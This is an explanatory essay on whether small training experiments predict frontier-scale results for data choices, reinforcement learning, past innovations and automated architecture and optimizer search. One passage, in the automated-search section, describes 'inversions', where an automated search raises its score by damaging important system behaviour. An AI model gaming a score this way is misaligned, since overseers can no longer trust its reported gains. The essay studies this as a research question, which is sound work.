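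The 39% figure comes from one set of models and one way of running the tests. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten of the tasks with results from another research group and found that some trends changed completely. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, had an irregular curve in the first set of results and a clean one in the second, where the questions had a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second set of results because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. Some of the irregularity therefore comes from the tests, and better tests might raise the percentage.

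This is compatible with the finding that models with equal loss have similar skills. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models trained on the same data share roughly the same curve relating loss to task score, whatever their architecture. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that such curves often have awkward shapes. If a score stays at chance until loss falls to 2.5 and then climbs, two different architectures with a loss of 2.4 can have equal scores, yet no experiment with models at a loss of 3.0 will reveal the coming climb.

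The two groups also measured different things. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 1% and a wrong answer 10%. If training raises the correct answer's probability to 5%, the loss on that answer falls from 4.6 to 3.0, but the model still picks the wrong answer and its score doesn't change. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mamba never beat chance on one of the harder science tests, although its loss on the correct answers fell along a regular curve.

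A researcher comparing two architectures can often do without knowing the function g, because it is the same for both. But when comparing two datasets, each has its own unknown g, and a small run may show neither function in the range that matters. For this reason, Lourie and colleagues, whose 2026 paper defends small experiments for architectures, conclude that such experiments have limited power to predict the effects of changing the data.

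### How often small models pick the better dataset

That limitation would be serious if progress came mainly from better data. Epoch AI finds the case for this plausible and credits the best version to Beren Millidge. He points to the shift from raw web pages to heavily processed and synthetic text, and to the large sums developers spend on data. Training on another model's outputs can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute spent on the larger model. Nobody has measured what share of overall progress comes from data.

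In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether small models can guide the choice of training data. They prepared 25 datasets from well-known web collections, some of them mixtures or differently filtered versions of the same source. On each dataset they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds. Every model had 100 training tokens per parameter, about five times the usual recommendation, because developers often train small models for longer instead of using larger ones that cost more to run.

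The 25 datasets form 300 pairs. For each pair, Magnusson and colleagues checked which dataset gave billion-parameter models the higher average score on ten multiple-choice tests, and whether the same dataset came out ahead with smaller models. With 150-million-parameter models, it did about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the rule of thumb, each of these smaller models took about 2% as much compute as one with a billion parameters.

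Eighty percent accuracy is good enough to discard the worst candidates, but less useful for choosing between two good ones. Some of the pairs compare very different collections, which should be easy to rank, while others compare neighboring mixtures of the same two sources. On most tests, the target scores could also vary by as much as two points between billion-parameter runs that differed only in their random seed, so even a perfect method would sometimes appear wrong.

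Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting a trend through several model sizes, and none gave more correct decisions for its compute than ranking the datasets at one size. A ranking at one size cannot predict that one dataset will overtake another at a larger size, so its success suggests that such crossings were fairly rare between these sizes. But the fitted curves often crossed, and the researchers found it hard to tell real crossings from noise.

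Researchers using small models chose datasets more accurately when they looked at the probability of the correct answer instead of counting correct answers, because the probability can rise long before the score does. On two programming tests, counting correct answers in small models was nearly useless, while using the probability led to the better dataset about 80% of the time. With this measure, choices on several tests were right more than 80% of the time using only 0.01% of the target model's compute, or roughly a minute on an H100 at full speed. On two mathematics tests, choices stayed close to guesswork even with this measure. Near the target size, counting correct answers became the better measure.

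The largest runs in *DataDecide* used about 7×10^20 FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute in a 10^27 FLOP run. The 80% figure therefore applies only to predictions from one small size to another that is not much larger. Nobody has published a comparable figure for a frontier laboratory's choices based on its own scaling ladder.

### The learning rate can decide which dataset wins

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object that Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for every dataset. In a company, one team often picks the data and another then tunes the settings to suit it. Datasets should therefore be compared by how good they are after that tuning. Fixed settings can distort the comparison, as they do between architectures.

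They demonstrated this with DCLM, a filtered web collection, and a version with more of the repeated text removed. For a model with 125 million parameters, the original was better at one ordinary learning rate, but a slight increase to another ordinary rate made the stricter version better.

A simplified calculation for a single training step suggests why. If η is the learning rate, the step changes the test loss by about

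−η·a + (η²/2)·b

Here a measures how closely the step's direction matches the direction that would lower the test loss, and b measures how sharply the loss curves along the step. For example, one dataset might have a = 1 and b = 10, and another a = 0.9 and b = 4. At a learning rate of 0.01, the first lowers the loss slightly more, by 0.0095 against 0.0088. At 0.1, the second lowers it more, by 0.07 against 0.05, because the larger step overshoots more on the first dataset.

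Wang and colleagues propose training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times below normal, so that the second term hardly matters. They tested this on 23 datasets in more than 20,000 runs, and tuned the larger models separately for each dataset. The rank correlation between the small models' ordering of the datasets and the larger model's was below 0.75 at normal learning rates and above 0.92 at the tiny ones. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the small models went from putting at most 78% of dataset pairs in the right order to about 88%.

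A model trained at such a low learning rate learns little, so the test mainly measures how closely the training data resembles the test text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that the resemblance also limits how well a tuned model can do. That may be less true outside their experiments, because their main test text came from the Pile, a mixed collection of web pages, papers and code, and ten of their 23 datasets were mixtures drawn from the same collection. However, the method also improved predictions for most benchmarks. Their largest models had a billion parameters, and no model trained on the same text twice.

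### Filtering, and what happens when text runs out

Repetition is central to the best-documented reversal in data selection. Developers usually discard most web data before training. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) claims that with enough compute, keeping all of it is better.

The researchers could not afford to train on the whole web, so they drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from a collection of 240 trillion and applied five standard filters to it. The mildest kept about half of the sample. RefinedWeb, a combination of several filters, kept 13%, and the strictest, DCLM-Baseline, kept 2.1%. They then trained models of different sizes for many passes over each version and measured loss on three cleaner collections of text.

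The unfiltered sample went from the worst choice with little compute to the best with the most compute. Model size mattered as well as training time. For a model with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered text showed no sign of ever overtaking most of the filtered versions, even after 100 billion tokens. From 330 million parameters upward, it beat all five filters after enough training.

This is probably because the filtered versions ran out of new information for the model to learn. Training on 10 billion tokens means 15 passes over the full sample but about 700 over the strictest selection. A large model can learn to treat junk separately from useful text and still learn from whatever the junk contains. Mohri and colleagues tested this by adding web documents with the words in random order. In a 330-million-parameter model, adding moderate amounts of this text eventually lowered the loss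 below that of the original sample.

So the reversal depends on compute relative to the supply of text, not on compute alone. A developer who could always find more good text would have no reason to add bad text. The usual small experiment is therefore misleading, because it takes a small amount of text from a huge filtered collection and never repeats any of it, whereas the large run it is supposed to inform may have to repeat the same collection several times. Mohri and colleagues found the reversal in small models because they shrank the supply of text along with the compute.

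*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), an earlier study of models that link images and text, found a milder version of the same effect. Keeping only the top 10–20% of the data worked best at the smallest compute budget, but the ranking of the filters was completely reversed at 20 times that budget. Even the loosest filter discarded 60% of the data, so the result supports relaxing filters as compute grows, not dropping them.

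How close frontier developers are to this point depends on the filter. At 20 tokens per parameter, a dense model trained with 10^27 FLOP would use about 58 trillion tokens. That is less than two passes over the tokens RefinedWeb's filters would keep from the 240 trillion, but about 15 passes over the 3.8 trillion in DCLM-Baseline. Earlier work cited by Mohri and colleagues found that repeating data helps less after around four passes. DCLM-Baseline's filter, the strictest public one, may therefore already be too strict for the largest runs.

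Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with RefinedWeb on samples of up to 10 billion tokens and extrapolated to the full collection. They estimate that text with no filtering at all could become the better choice at around 10^30 FLOP, a thousand times the compute of the largest current runs. If frontier compute keeps growing fivefold a year, runs will reach that scale in a little over four years. But the full collection is 24,000 times the size of the largest sample, and the projection leaves out other options for a developer short of text, such as repeating the best pages more often than the rest or generating new text with another model.

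These results are also measured in loss, so the difficulties described above apply. Mohri and colleagues cite a finding by Saada and colleagues that a quality filter can improve benchmark scores without improving the loss on high-quality text. A filter could therefore still be worthwhile for some skills after it has stopped helping on average.

Developers sometimes filter data instead to keep a model from learning about a particular subject, and the effect of this filtering grows with scale. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that loss on the removed subject then falls with a smaller exponent as compute grows. A small test would therefore understate how far the filtered model lags on that subject at larger scale.

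### Why small models say little about reinforcement learning

Developers now usually train a model on text first and then with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Forethought thinks that applying this method to models that reason in writing before they answer has probably caused the largest single jump in AI performance in recent years.

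Reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each problem. If 20% of its attempts succeed, it solves 97% of the problems at least once. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, it solves fewer than 2% and learns almost nothing from the rest, because no attempt is better than the others. A small model can therefore fail with a training method that would work well on a large one. Easier problems would give the small model more successes, but the researcher would then be testing the method on a different task.

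Forethought reports that small models also level off far below larger ones, and thinks the gains from reinforcement learning probably grow with scale. It calls the evidence suggestive but inconclusive. Researchers have not measured a compute-equivalent gain for reinforcement learning, as they have for the Transformer. Measuring one would be hard because reinforcement learning comes last, so its results depend on every earlier choice of data and training. Its main benefit may also be on problems unlike those in training, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that.

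Khatri and colleagues (2025) made the largest public attempt to find regular curves, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, with experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so the power laws used for loss are a poor fit. They used an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, instead:

R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R_0 is the initial success rate, and A is the ceiling the method approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the success rate rises. A method can be better because it has a higher ceiling or because it reaches the same ceiling sooner. Khatri and colleagues found that many popular adjustments, such as how to average the errors or how to order the problems, mostly affected speed, while other choices changed the ceiling.

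The distinction matters because a short run mostly shows speed. For example, two methods might both start at a 20% success rate, with B equal to 1. The first has a ceiling of 50% and gets halfway from 20% to its ceiling after 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 60% and takes 4,000 GPU-hours to get halfway.

| GPU-hours | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35% | 28% |
| 8,000 | 47% | 47% |
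| 16,000 | 48% | 52% |

Khatri and colleagues saw reversals of this kind. For example, letting the model write longer answers slowed its early progress but raised its performance ceiling. They argue that a researcher can identify such methods early by fitting a curve to the scores so far instead of comparing them directly.

Their main check was a run of 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. The curve they fitted to the first half predicted the second half well. This extrapolated by a factor of two within a single run, compared with a factor of 10,000 for GPT-4's loss. The result shows that a developer can decide partway through whether a run is worth continuing. Predicting whether the best method for a small model will also be the best for a much larger one is a separate and harder problem, because the small model may never succeed often enough to show a curve at all.

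## Whether the largest advances were found in small experiments

Published papers show how much compute researchers were using when they found the ideas that matter most today. This record helps show whether small experiments are useful for finding new ideas as well as testing existing ones. If the Transformer and mixture-of-experts had shown their value only in very large runs, small experiments would be a poor place to look for their successors.

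Developing an idea involves three steps that may need very different amounts of compute. Someone has to think of it, which may take none, and someone has to show that it works well enough to interest others. A developer then has to check that it still works at close to frontier scale before using it in a frontier run. Mixture-of-experts went through these steps slowly. Researchers proposed it in 1991, it produced large gains in language models in 2017, and DeepSeek was still testing new versions with far more compute in 2024.

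### The case that large advances needed large compute

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Josephson argues that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute "to develop and validate". If so, AI systems working with fixed hardware would struggle to find the next ones. His essay, written for Epoch AI's newsletter, summarizes *LLM-e Guess* (Foley, Guo et al., 2025), a study he carried out with others at the University of Chicago.

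The study sorts ideas into two groups. Compute-independent ideas give similar gains at low and high compute, while compute-dependent ideas help little or even hurt at low compute but help a lot at high compute. Foley and colleagues classified four ideas as compute-dependent and estimated their gains from published results.

| Compute-dependent idea | Estimated gain | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
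| Transformer | 10–50× | Translation models from 2017 |
| Mixture-of-experts | 7–11× | Switch Transformer and DeepSeek-V3, each against dense models |
| Sparse attention | 4.8× | Models trained on a standard Wikipedia text |
| Multi-query attention | 1× in training, 12× in generating text | A translation model with 211 million parameters |

The three compute-independent ideas have smaller gains, from 1.7× to 4×. They are rotary encoding, layer normalization (which rescales the network's values) and FlashAttention, which organizes the attention calculation to suit the chip's memory.

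Josephson's estimate that compute-dependent ideas account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain looks too high, even on the study's own figures. The training gains multiply to between 340× and 2,700× for the compute-dependent ideas and between 6× and 11× for the others. On a logarithmic scale, the compute-dependent ideas account for about three-quarters of the total.

A bigger problem is that the highest estimate in the table, 10–50× for the Transformer, comes from small models. Foley and colleagues compared Transformers trained with 3.3×10^18 and 2.3×10^19 FLOP to rival models trained with far more. An H100 at full speed could train the larger Transformer in under seven hours. The study therefore uses a gain already visible in small runs as evidence that it appears only in large ones. It also cites earlier work in which LSTMs were more efficient than Transformers at small scale, but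 on Gundlach and colleagues' curves, Transformers overtake LSTMs near 10^13 FLOP, which is too little compute for any useful experiment.

### An experiment that could not settle the question

Foley and colleagues tested their classification on a reduced version of GPT-2, with about 165 million parameters by Josephson's count. They trained it for 50,000 steps, added one change at a time, and recorded how early each variant reached the baseline's loss. Layer normalization gave a gain of 2.2–2.4×. Rotary encoding gave 1.4–1.5×, close to the 1.44× that Gundlach and colleagues measured in a much smaller model. Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together gave about 3.5×.

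Part of this gain comes only from restoring layer normalization, a standard component that the real GPT-2 has and the baseline lacked. The study also calculates compute in an odd way. It multiplies the number of steps by how busy the chip was, so faster software looks like extra compute. As a result, FlashAttention gets a gain of only 0.7–0.8×, even though it left the loss unchanged and cut training time from 330 to 250 minutes. This probably also explains why the detailed results list 3.0–3.1× for the combination, while the abstract gives 3.5×.

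The experiment shows that some improvements help small models, but it hardly tests the claim about the large advances. The researchers didn't compare the Transformer with an older design, and their model was too small for them to implement mixture-of-experts. Their simple version of sparse attention gave unreliable results. Multi-query attention was the only compute-dependent idea they tested properly, and its result was 0.91×.

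A later version of the study used two model sizes, about 50 and 110 million parameters. The combined gain from the three supposedly compute-independent changes fell from 3.48× in the smaller model to 1.80× in the larger, although such changes are meant to help equally at every size. This version also acknowledges that researchers may first find compute-dependent ideas in small experiments, so its argument for large compute now rests mainly on the need to validate those ideas.

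The result for multi-query attention says little, because the method isn't meant to lower the loss. A Transformer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. When it generates text, it has to reload each head's stored information about earlier tokens at every step, and chips move data much more slowly than they calculate. Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, had all the heads share one set of stored information. Apart from constant factors, the amount of data moved per calculation is

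standard attention: n/d + 1/b

multi-query attention: 1/d + n/(d·h) + 1/b

where n is the length of the text, d the width of the model, h the number of heads and b the number of texts generated at once. Sharing divides the troublesome term n/d by the number of heads. With n and d both 8,192, 64 heads and 1,000 texts at once, the ratio falls from about 1 to about 0.017.

The benefit was already plain in a small model with 211 million parameters and eight heads. The time to generate a token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, while translation quality was slightly worse on most measures. Foley and colleagues quote these times, but write that the method's benefits were not immediately apparent because early tests used small models. A more likely reason for its slow adoption is that few people in 2019 cared about the cost of generating text. Anyone who did could have calculated from the formula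 that the savings would matter more with longer texts and more heads.

The classification is also stricter than a researcher needs. A researcher can still identify a useful idea whose gain changes with scale, as long as small runs or a formula make the gain predictable. A gain that starts at 2× and grows to 50× is easier to find than one that stays at 1.1×, although only the second would count as compute-independent in the study.

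### How much compute the original experiments used

The original papers allow a rough check on the compute behind the three best-known ideas.

| Idea | Compute per run (FLOP) | Time on one H100 at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 3.3×10^18 and 2.3×10^19 | 1 and 6 hours |
| Mixture-of-experts (2017) | About 6×10^17 to 8×10^18 | 11 minutes to 2 hours |
| Multi-query attention (2019) | About 4×10^18 to 10^19 | 1 to 3 hours |

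The Transformer figures come from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). The mixture-of-experts figures are calculated from the training times, chip counts and measured speeds that *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) gives for its main language models. The translation models in that paper took more compute to train, up to 1.2×10^20 FLOP by the estimate in *Attention Is All You Need*. The multi-query figures come from the rule of thumb based on parameters and tokens.

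These experiments were large enough to show clear gains. The mixture-of-experts model that needed the least computation slightly outperformed the best published LSTM after the same number of passes over the text, with 6% of the LSTM's computation. The smaller Transformer beat every earlier system at translating English into German, including combinations of several models. The first encouraging results may well have come from even smaller runs, since papers usually report the final experiments.

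So not all the largest advances needed large compute to develop, at least by today's standards. But 10^19 FLOP was relatively much larger in 2017. "Attention Is All You Need" compared its larger Transformer with translation systems that had used up to 1.2×10^21 FLOP, about 50 times as much compute. That Transformer was therefore comparable to a near-frontier experiment in machine translation, where it set a new record. The same run would now use about one forty-millionth of the compute of a 10^27 FLOP frontier run.

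Whether this matters depends on why the early experiments succeeded. If an idea like the Transformer shows its value at about 10^19 FLOP however large other models are, experiments of that size are as useful now as they were then, and a laboratory can run millions of them. But researchers may already have found most of the ideas that such small experiments can detect. The remaining ideas would then need larger tests, and discovery would require more compute over time.

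### The compute behind 36 innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) covers a broader sample than three famous ideas. It lists 36 innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used in pretraining, and estimates the total compute used for the experiments in each original paper. The table groups these estimates by size.

| Compute in the original experiments (FLOP) | Innovations | Years |
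|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 9 | 2014–2023 |
| Below 10^20 | 5 | 2015–2021 |
| 10^20 to 10^21 | 4 | 2019–2023 |
| 10^21 to 10^22 | 6 | 2018–2024 |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | 5 | 2019–2024 |
| Above 10^23 | 7 | 2022–2024 |

Barnett calculates that researchers could have developed about half of the innovations if their compute had been capped at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2. This is good evidence that a lot of useful work needs little compute. However, eight of the nine innovations in the first row are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, mostly by spreading it over many chips. Researchers don't need a long training run to test them, because the trained model would be identical. Of the 27 innovations whose experiments used a significant amount of compute, 18 used more than 10^21 FLOP.

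All five innovations in the second row appeared by 2021, and all seven in the last row appeared in 2022 or later. Among innovations that used significant compute, Barnett finds that the amount grew by a factor of 2.53 a year, and he projects a median of 10^24 FLOP by 2028 if the trend continues. New ideas may have become harder to find in small runs, or researchers may have used more compute because they had more. Barnett expects that they would have run smaller experiments if compute had been more limited.

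The compute used in published experiments is growing 2.53-fold a year, about half the fivefold growth that Epoch AI estimates for frontier training compute. If both trends hold, published experiments will keep getting smaller relative to the largest runs. This counts against the idea that discovery requires a fixed fraction of frontier compute.

Experiments on newer versions of the early ideas used much more compute than the original experiments. Those for grouped-query attention, in which small groups of heads share stored information, took 1.9×10^21 FLOP, and those for DeepSeek's refined mixture-of-experts took 1.2×10^23. These figures are totals for whole papers, so comparing them with the single runs above overstates the increase, but it is still large. Careful extrapolation from smaller models might have led to the same designs, but nobody has shown that it would.

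Barnett's totals are a lower bound on the compute that researchers used, because papers often leave out failed and preliminary experiments. The totals also exclude later tests by other groups. But the same discoveries may have been possible with less compute than he counted, since some of the reported runs may have been unnecessary. He could study only open models, so his data omit innovations that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google kept to themselves.

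### Proving an idea for a large run

Validation probably takes far more compute than discovery. In a 2025 interview that Foley and colleagues quote, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean described researchers trying many ideas at small scale, testing the promising ones at medium scale and moving those that still worked to larger experiments. One guess from outside the frontier laboratories is that developers usually validate new training methods using at least 1% of the final run's compute. For a run of 10^27 FLOP, that would mean a test of at least 10^25 FLOP, or about 12 days on ten thousand H100s at full speed.

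No published figures support that guess, but it fits the failures described earlier, such as HybridNorm's breakdown at 3 billion parameters. It is also compatible with discovery in small runs, since a researcher could find an idea at 10^19 FLOP and still need a million times as much compute to justify including it in the next frontier model.

Tom Davidson argued that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. In reply, Josephson accepts that laboratories can probably identify compute-dependent ideas without constant frontier runs, but points out that their "small" experiments may use dozens or hundreds of H100s. A hundred H100s running at full speed for a week perform about 6×10^22 operations. That is over 2,000 times the compute used to train the larger 2017 Transformer, but less than a ten-thousandth of a 10^27 FLOP run. On this view, laboratories need substantial compute to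 find the best ideas, but far less than a full frontier run.

### Ideas that left no record

The Transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention are famous because their benefits were large, which also made them easy to notice. Josephson cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that frontier companies often find gains of about 1.2×, sometimes 2× and only occasionally 10×. With Gundlach and colleagues' exponent for Transformers, a 1.2× gain lowers the reducible loss by only 1.7%, a difference that poor tuning or random variation can easily hide. A history of 10× ideas is therefore weak evidence of how well small tests pick out the more common 1.2× ones.

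The record also omits rejected ideas, which is a more serious gap. Suppose 100 ideas would help at frontier scale but only 20 of them look good in small runs. If laboratories scale up only the ideas that look good in small runs, they will find those 20 and miss the other 80. Every success in the record will then have started in a small experiment, just as it would if all 100 had looked good in small runs.

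Researchers nearly missed the value of mixture-of-experts. Shazeer and colleagues write that earlier work on activating only parts of a neural network had shown no massive improvements, and they blame this partly on datasets of at most 600,000 images. In their own tests on about a billion words, adding experts lowered perplexity, a measure derived from loss, by up to 24% compared with a model using similar compute. With 100 billion words, the reduction reached 39%. The earlier experiments had used too little data to show the idea's value, but more data alone might not have been enough, because the researchers also had to solve problems with chips and networks.

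Multi-token prediction is the clearest exception to the pattern of advances being found in small experiments. Gloeckle and colleagues' experiments used 3.85×10^23 FLOP, the highest total on Barnett's list. The method made their smaller models worse, so they would have had good reason to drop the idea if they had stopped there.

Nobody knows how many of the ideas that researchers dropped after small tests would have worked at large scale. To find out, a laboratory would have to train a random sample of them at large scale, using compute it could otherwise give to ideas that passed.

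## Automated search that tests ideas on small models

Automated systems can now try hundreds or thousands of training ideas with little human help, and they drop most of them after one test on a small model. The number of good ideas this test misses therefore matters even more for these systems than for human researchers.

In a typical system, a program changes the training code, trains a small model with the change and scores the result. It keeps the change only if the score improves, then tries another. The better systems retest the changes they keep in larger models. Older systems made random edits or chose from a fixed set of parts. In current ones, a language model reads the results of earlier attempts and then writes the code for the next change.

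### The arithmetic of screening

Suppose a system generates 1,000 ideas, of which 20 would help at frontier scale. The small test passes 80% of those 20 and 10% of the other 980, which gives 16 ideas that would help and 98 that would not. The laboratory then has to test all 114 at large scale, or about seven for each idea that helps.

If p is the share of ideas that help at scale, s the share of these that pass the small test and f the share of the others that pass, the number of large tests per real gain is

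(p·s + (1 − p)·f) / (p·s)

Only 14% of the ideas that pass the small-scale test are real gains, so the laboratory would need about seven large tests to find each real gain, compared with 50 if it skipped the small-scale test. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Ideas passed | Real gains among them | Large tests per real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 114 | 16 | 7.1 |
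| 1% of useless ideas pass, not 10% | 26 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 40% of good ideas pass, not 80% | 106 | 8 | 13 |
| 2 ideas in 1,000 are good, not 20 | 101 | 1.6 | 63 |
| A medium-sized test follows the small one | 24 | 14 | 1.7 |

The last row assumes that the medium-sized test passes 90% of the good ideas that reach it and 10% of the useless ones. If a small test takes a thousandth of the compute of a large one and a medium test takes a thirtieth, adding the medium stage reduces the program's total compute from the equivalent of 115 large tests to 29. It also causes the program to miss one or two more good ideas.

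This saving depends on the two tests giving wrong results for different ideas. A useless idea that passed the first test by luck will probably fail the second, but an idea that passed because it helps small models may pass again if its gain has not yet faded at the medium size.

The small test also rejects four of the 20 good ideas, and later stages can't recover them. The loss could be larger without anyone noticing. Suppose five of the 20 help only at large scale, so that in small models they pass no more often than useless ideas. The expected number of lost ideas then rises from 4 to 7.5, but the number of large tests per real gain rises only from 7.1 to 8.8, which a laboratory could easily mistake for bad luck. Running large tests on 100 randomly chosen rejects would hardly help, because the laboratory should expect to find about 0.5 good ideas in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

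### Why the winning score is too high

A search usually promotes the ideas with the best scores, and a top score is partly luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a standard formula for the size of this effect. Let the true gains of the candidates have a standard deviation of s, and let measurement add independent noise with a standard deviation of e. The best of K candidates then scores, on average,

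κ·√(s² + e²)

above the average candidate, where κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.0 for 4 candidates, 1.8 for 16 and 3.2 for 1,000. The real part of this lead is only the fraction s²/(s² + e²).

For example, suppose true gains on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 0.3 points and noise has a standard deviation of 0.4. The highest-scoring of 1,000 ideas will score about 1.6 points above average, but its true lead will be only about 0.6. With the same compute, the system could train 250 ideas four times each and average the scores, which halves the noise. The winner would then score only about 1.0 points above average, but it would be a better idea, with a true lead of about 0.7.

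Hu and Tang measured the effect in language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, a process that involves no training. When each rewrite was scored on the same 16 questions, accuracy with the final instructions was 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on 600 new ones. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Only 4 to 39% of the rewrites proposed after the first were real improvements, depending on the model and task.

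A version that won partly by luck can also make the search reject later improvements. If luck added two points to the current version's score, a new idea that is really one point better will look one point worse. Hu and Tang found a pattern consistent with this but did not show that it caused the loops to miss improvements.

Their results for confirmation are less encouraging than the screening arithmetic. One rule chose the best rewrite on half of the questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. Over whole runs, this did no better than accepting whatever scored highest, possibly because splitting a small test leaves two even noisier ones. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions doesn't improve the search, but it did remove the exaggeration in the reported gain on average. Individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

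These figures don't apply directly to training experiments. Validation loss averages over so many tokens that the choice of test text adds little noise, and most of the random variation comes from the training run. Unsuitable hyperparameters add further error, and Lourie and colleagues found that small models are especially sensitive to them.

Repeated runs don't help if the score measures the wrong thing. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes "inversions", in which a candidate gets a better overall score by damaging an important part of the system's behavior. An automated search is more likely to run into this than a person testing one idea, because it tries many changes and keeps whatever raises the score.

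### Architecture search

The result of an early automated search transferred well to a larger model. In 2017, Zoph and colleagues at Google searched for a building block for image classifiers using CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny images. They then stacked more copies of the best block into a larger network, NASNet, and trained it on ImageNet, which has over a million larger images. NASNet reached 82.7% accuracy, 1.2 points more than the best human-designed network, with 28% less computation. Searching only for a repeatable block, and leaving the network's size open, helped the result transfer.

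Searches for better Transformers had mixed results. In 2019, So and colleagues found the Evolved Transformer. Tay and colleagues later tested it at several sizes, and it beat the standard Transformer only at the smallest. In 2021, So and colleagues searched again, this time on small language models, and found Primer. Its two main changes were squaring the ReLU output in each layer and adding to attention a short convolution that mixes each token's values with those of its neighbors. The researchers reported that Primer's advantage grew with compute. With 1.9 billion parameters, it needed a third of the Transformer's training compute to reach the same score on a set of tasks.

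Developers did not adopt Primer as a whole, but some still use squared ReLU. Its ranking against SwiGLU, the industry's standard choice, varied in the tests described earlier, so an automated search on small models had found a competitive component.

### The search that found Lion

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, give the most detailed account of how the results of a search on small models can fail to carry over to large ones. They represented optimizers as short programs built from 45 mathematical functions. Starting from AdamW, the search repeatedly copied a good program, changed the copy by inserting, deleting or altering one line, and tested the result. Each test trained a tiny model for at most 20 minutes on one of Google's older AI chips. A search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but had to run only 20,000 to 30,000 of them,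 because the rest did the same calculations as programs it had already tested.

Good optimizers are very rare among possible programs. When the researchers tried over two million random programs on a task that needs little compute, the best was much worse than AdamW. This suggests that the 2% share of good ideas in the screening example is too high for random edits, though a language model trained on the research literature should propose good ideas more often.

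The researchers wanted optimizers for training jobs that could be more than 10,000 times larger than the tests. To see whether progress carried over, they also scored programs on a task about 500 times larger than the small one. At some point in a search, the best programs began getting worse on the larger task while still improving on the small one. The researchers call this meta-overfitting, because the search had fitted its optimizers to the peculiarities of the small task. It began 15% of the way through one search and 90% of the way through another. Across 50 searches, the later it began, the better the resulting programs tended to work on larger tasks.

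They responded with a funnel. Programs that did well on the small task went to one 10 times larger, and only those that beat the baseline there went to one 100 times larger. The researchers then simplified the survivors, partly by hand, on the theory that simpler programs were more likely to work elsewhere. Apart from a standard term that shrinks the weights, the final optimizer, Lion, is

u = sign(0.9·m + 0.1·g)

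m_new = 0.99·m + 0.01·g

where g is the correction to a parameter suggested by the current batch, m is a running average of earlier corrections and u is the direction of the step. Lion moves every parameter up or down by the same amount and, like Muon, stores only one running average per parameter.

Lion worked well in larger image models. It raised an 87-million-parameter model's ImageNet accuracy from 75.5% to 77.4%. In training on a much larger image collection, it matched AdamW's results with as little as a fifth of the compute. The gain was smaller when the training already used strong image distortions to prevent overfitting.

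For language models, the smaller tests did not predict the larger ones. On a collection of books, Lion was 1.5 times as fast as AdamW at 336 million parameters and twice as fast at 731 million, so its advantage seemed to be growing. But when the researchers trained models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens from a much larger collection, Lion's loss was no lower than that of the new baseline, the memory-saving optimizer Adafactor, though its average task scores were 0.4 to 1.0 points higher. Because the text and the baseline changed along with the model size, these results don't prove that Lion's advantage shrinks with scale.

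Later tests by other groups were less favorable to Lion. Kaddour and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of language model with a fixed amount of compute and found that Lion's gains disappeared when the baseline's learning rate finished decaying by the end of the run. Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer separately and found that Lion performed about as well as AdamW.

The funnel therefore produced an optimizer that works across many kinds of model and saves memory. Chen, Liang and colleagues report that Google uses it in a system that predicts clicks on search ads. But the funnel did not produce a reliable speed-up for language models. Testing an idea at 10 and 100 times the original size shows only that it works at those sizes, on those tasks, and against that baseline.

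### Language models that invent architectures

Current systems use language models to write new architectures instead of mutating old ones. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that searches for better forms of linear attention. One agent proposes a design and writes the code, another trains and debugs the model, and a third analyzes the results to inform the next attempt. Agents can also consult notes on about 100 research papers. The search started from DeltaNet, a linear-attention design that corrects what its memory already holds instead of only adding to it.

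| Stage | Parameters | Training tokens | Designs tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 | 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the filters |
| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion | About 150 | 105 kept their advantage |
| Final test | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 | All 5 beat DeltaNet on average |

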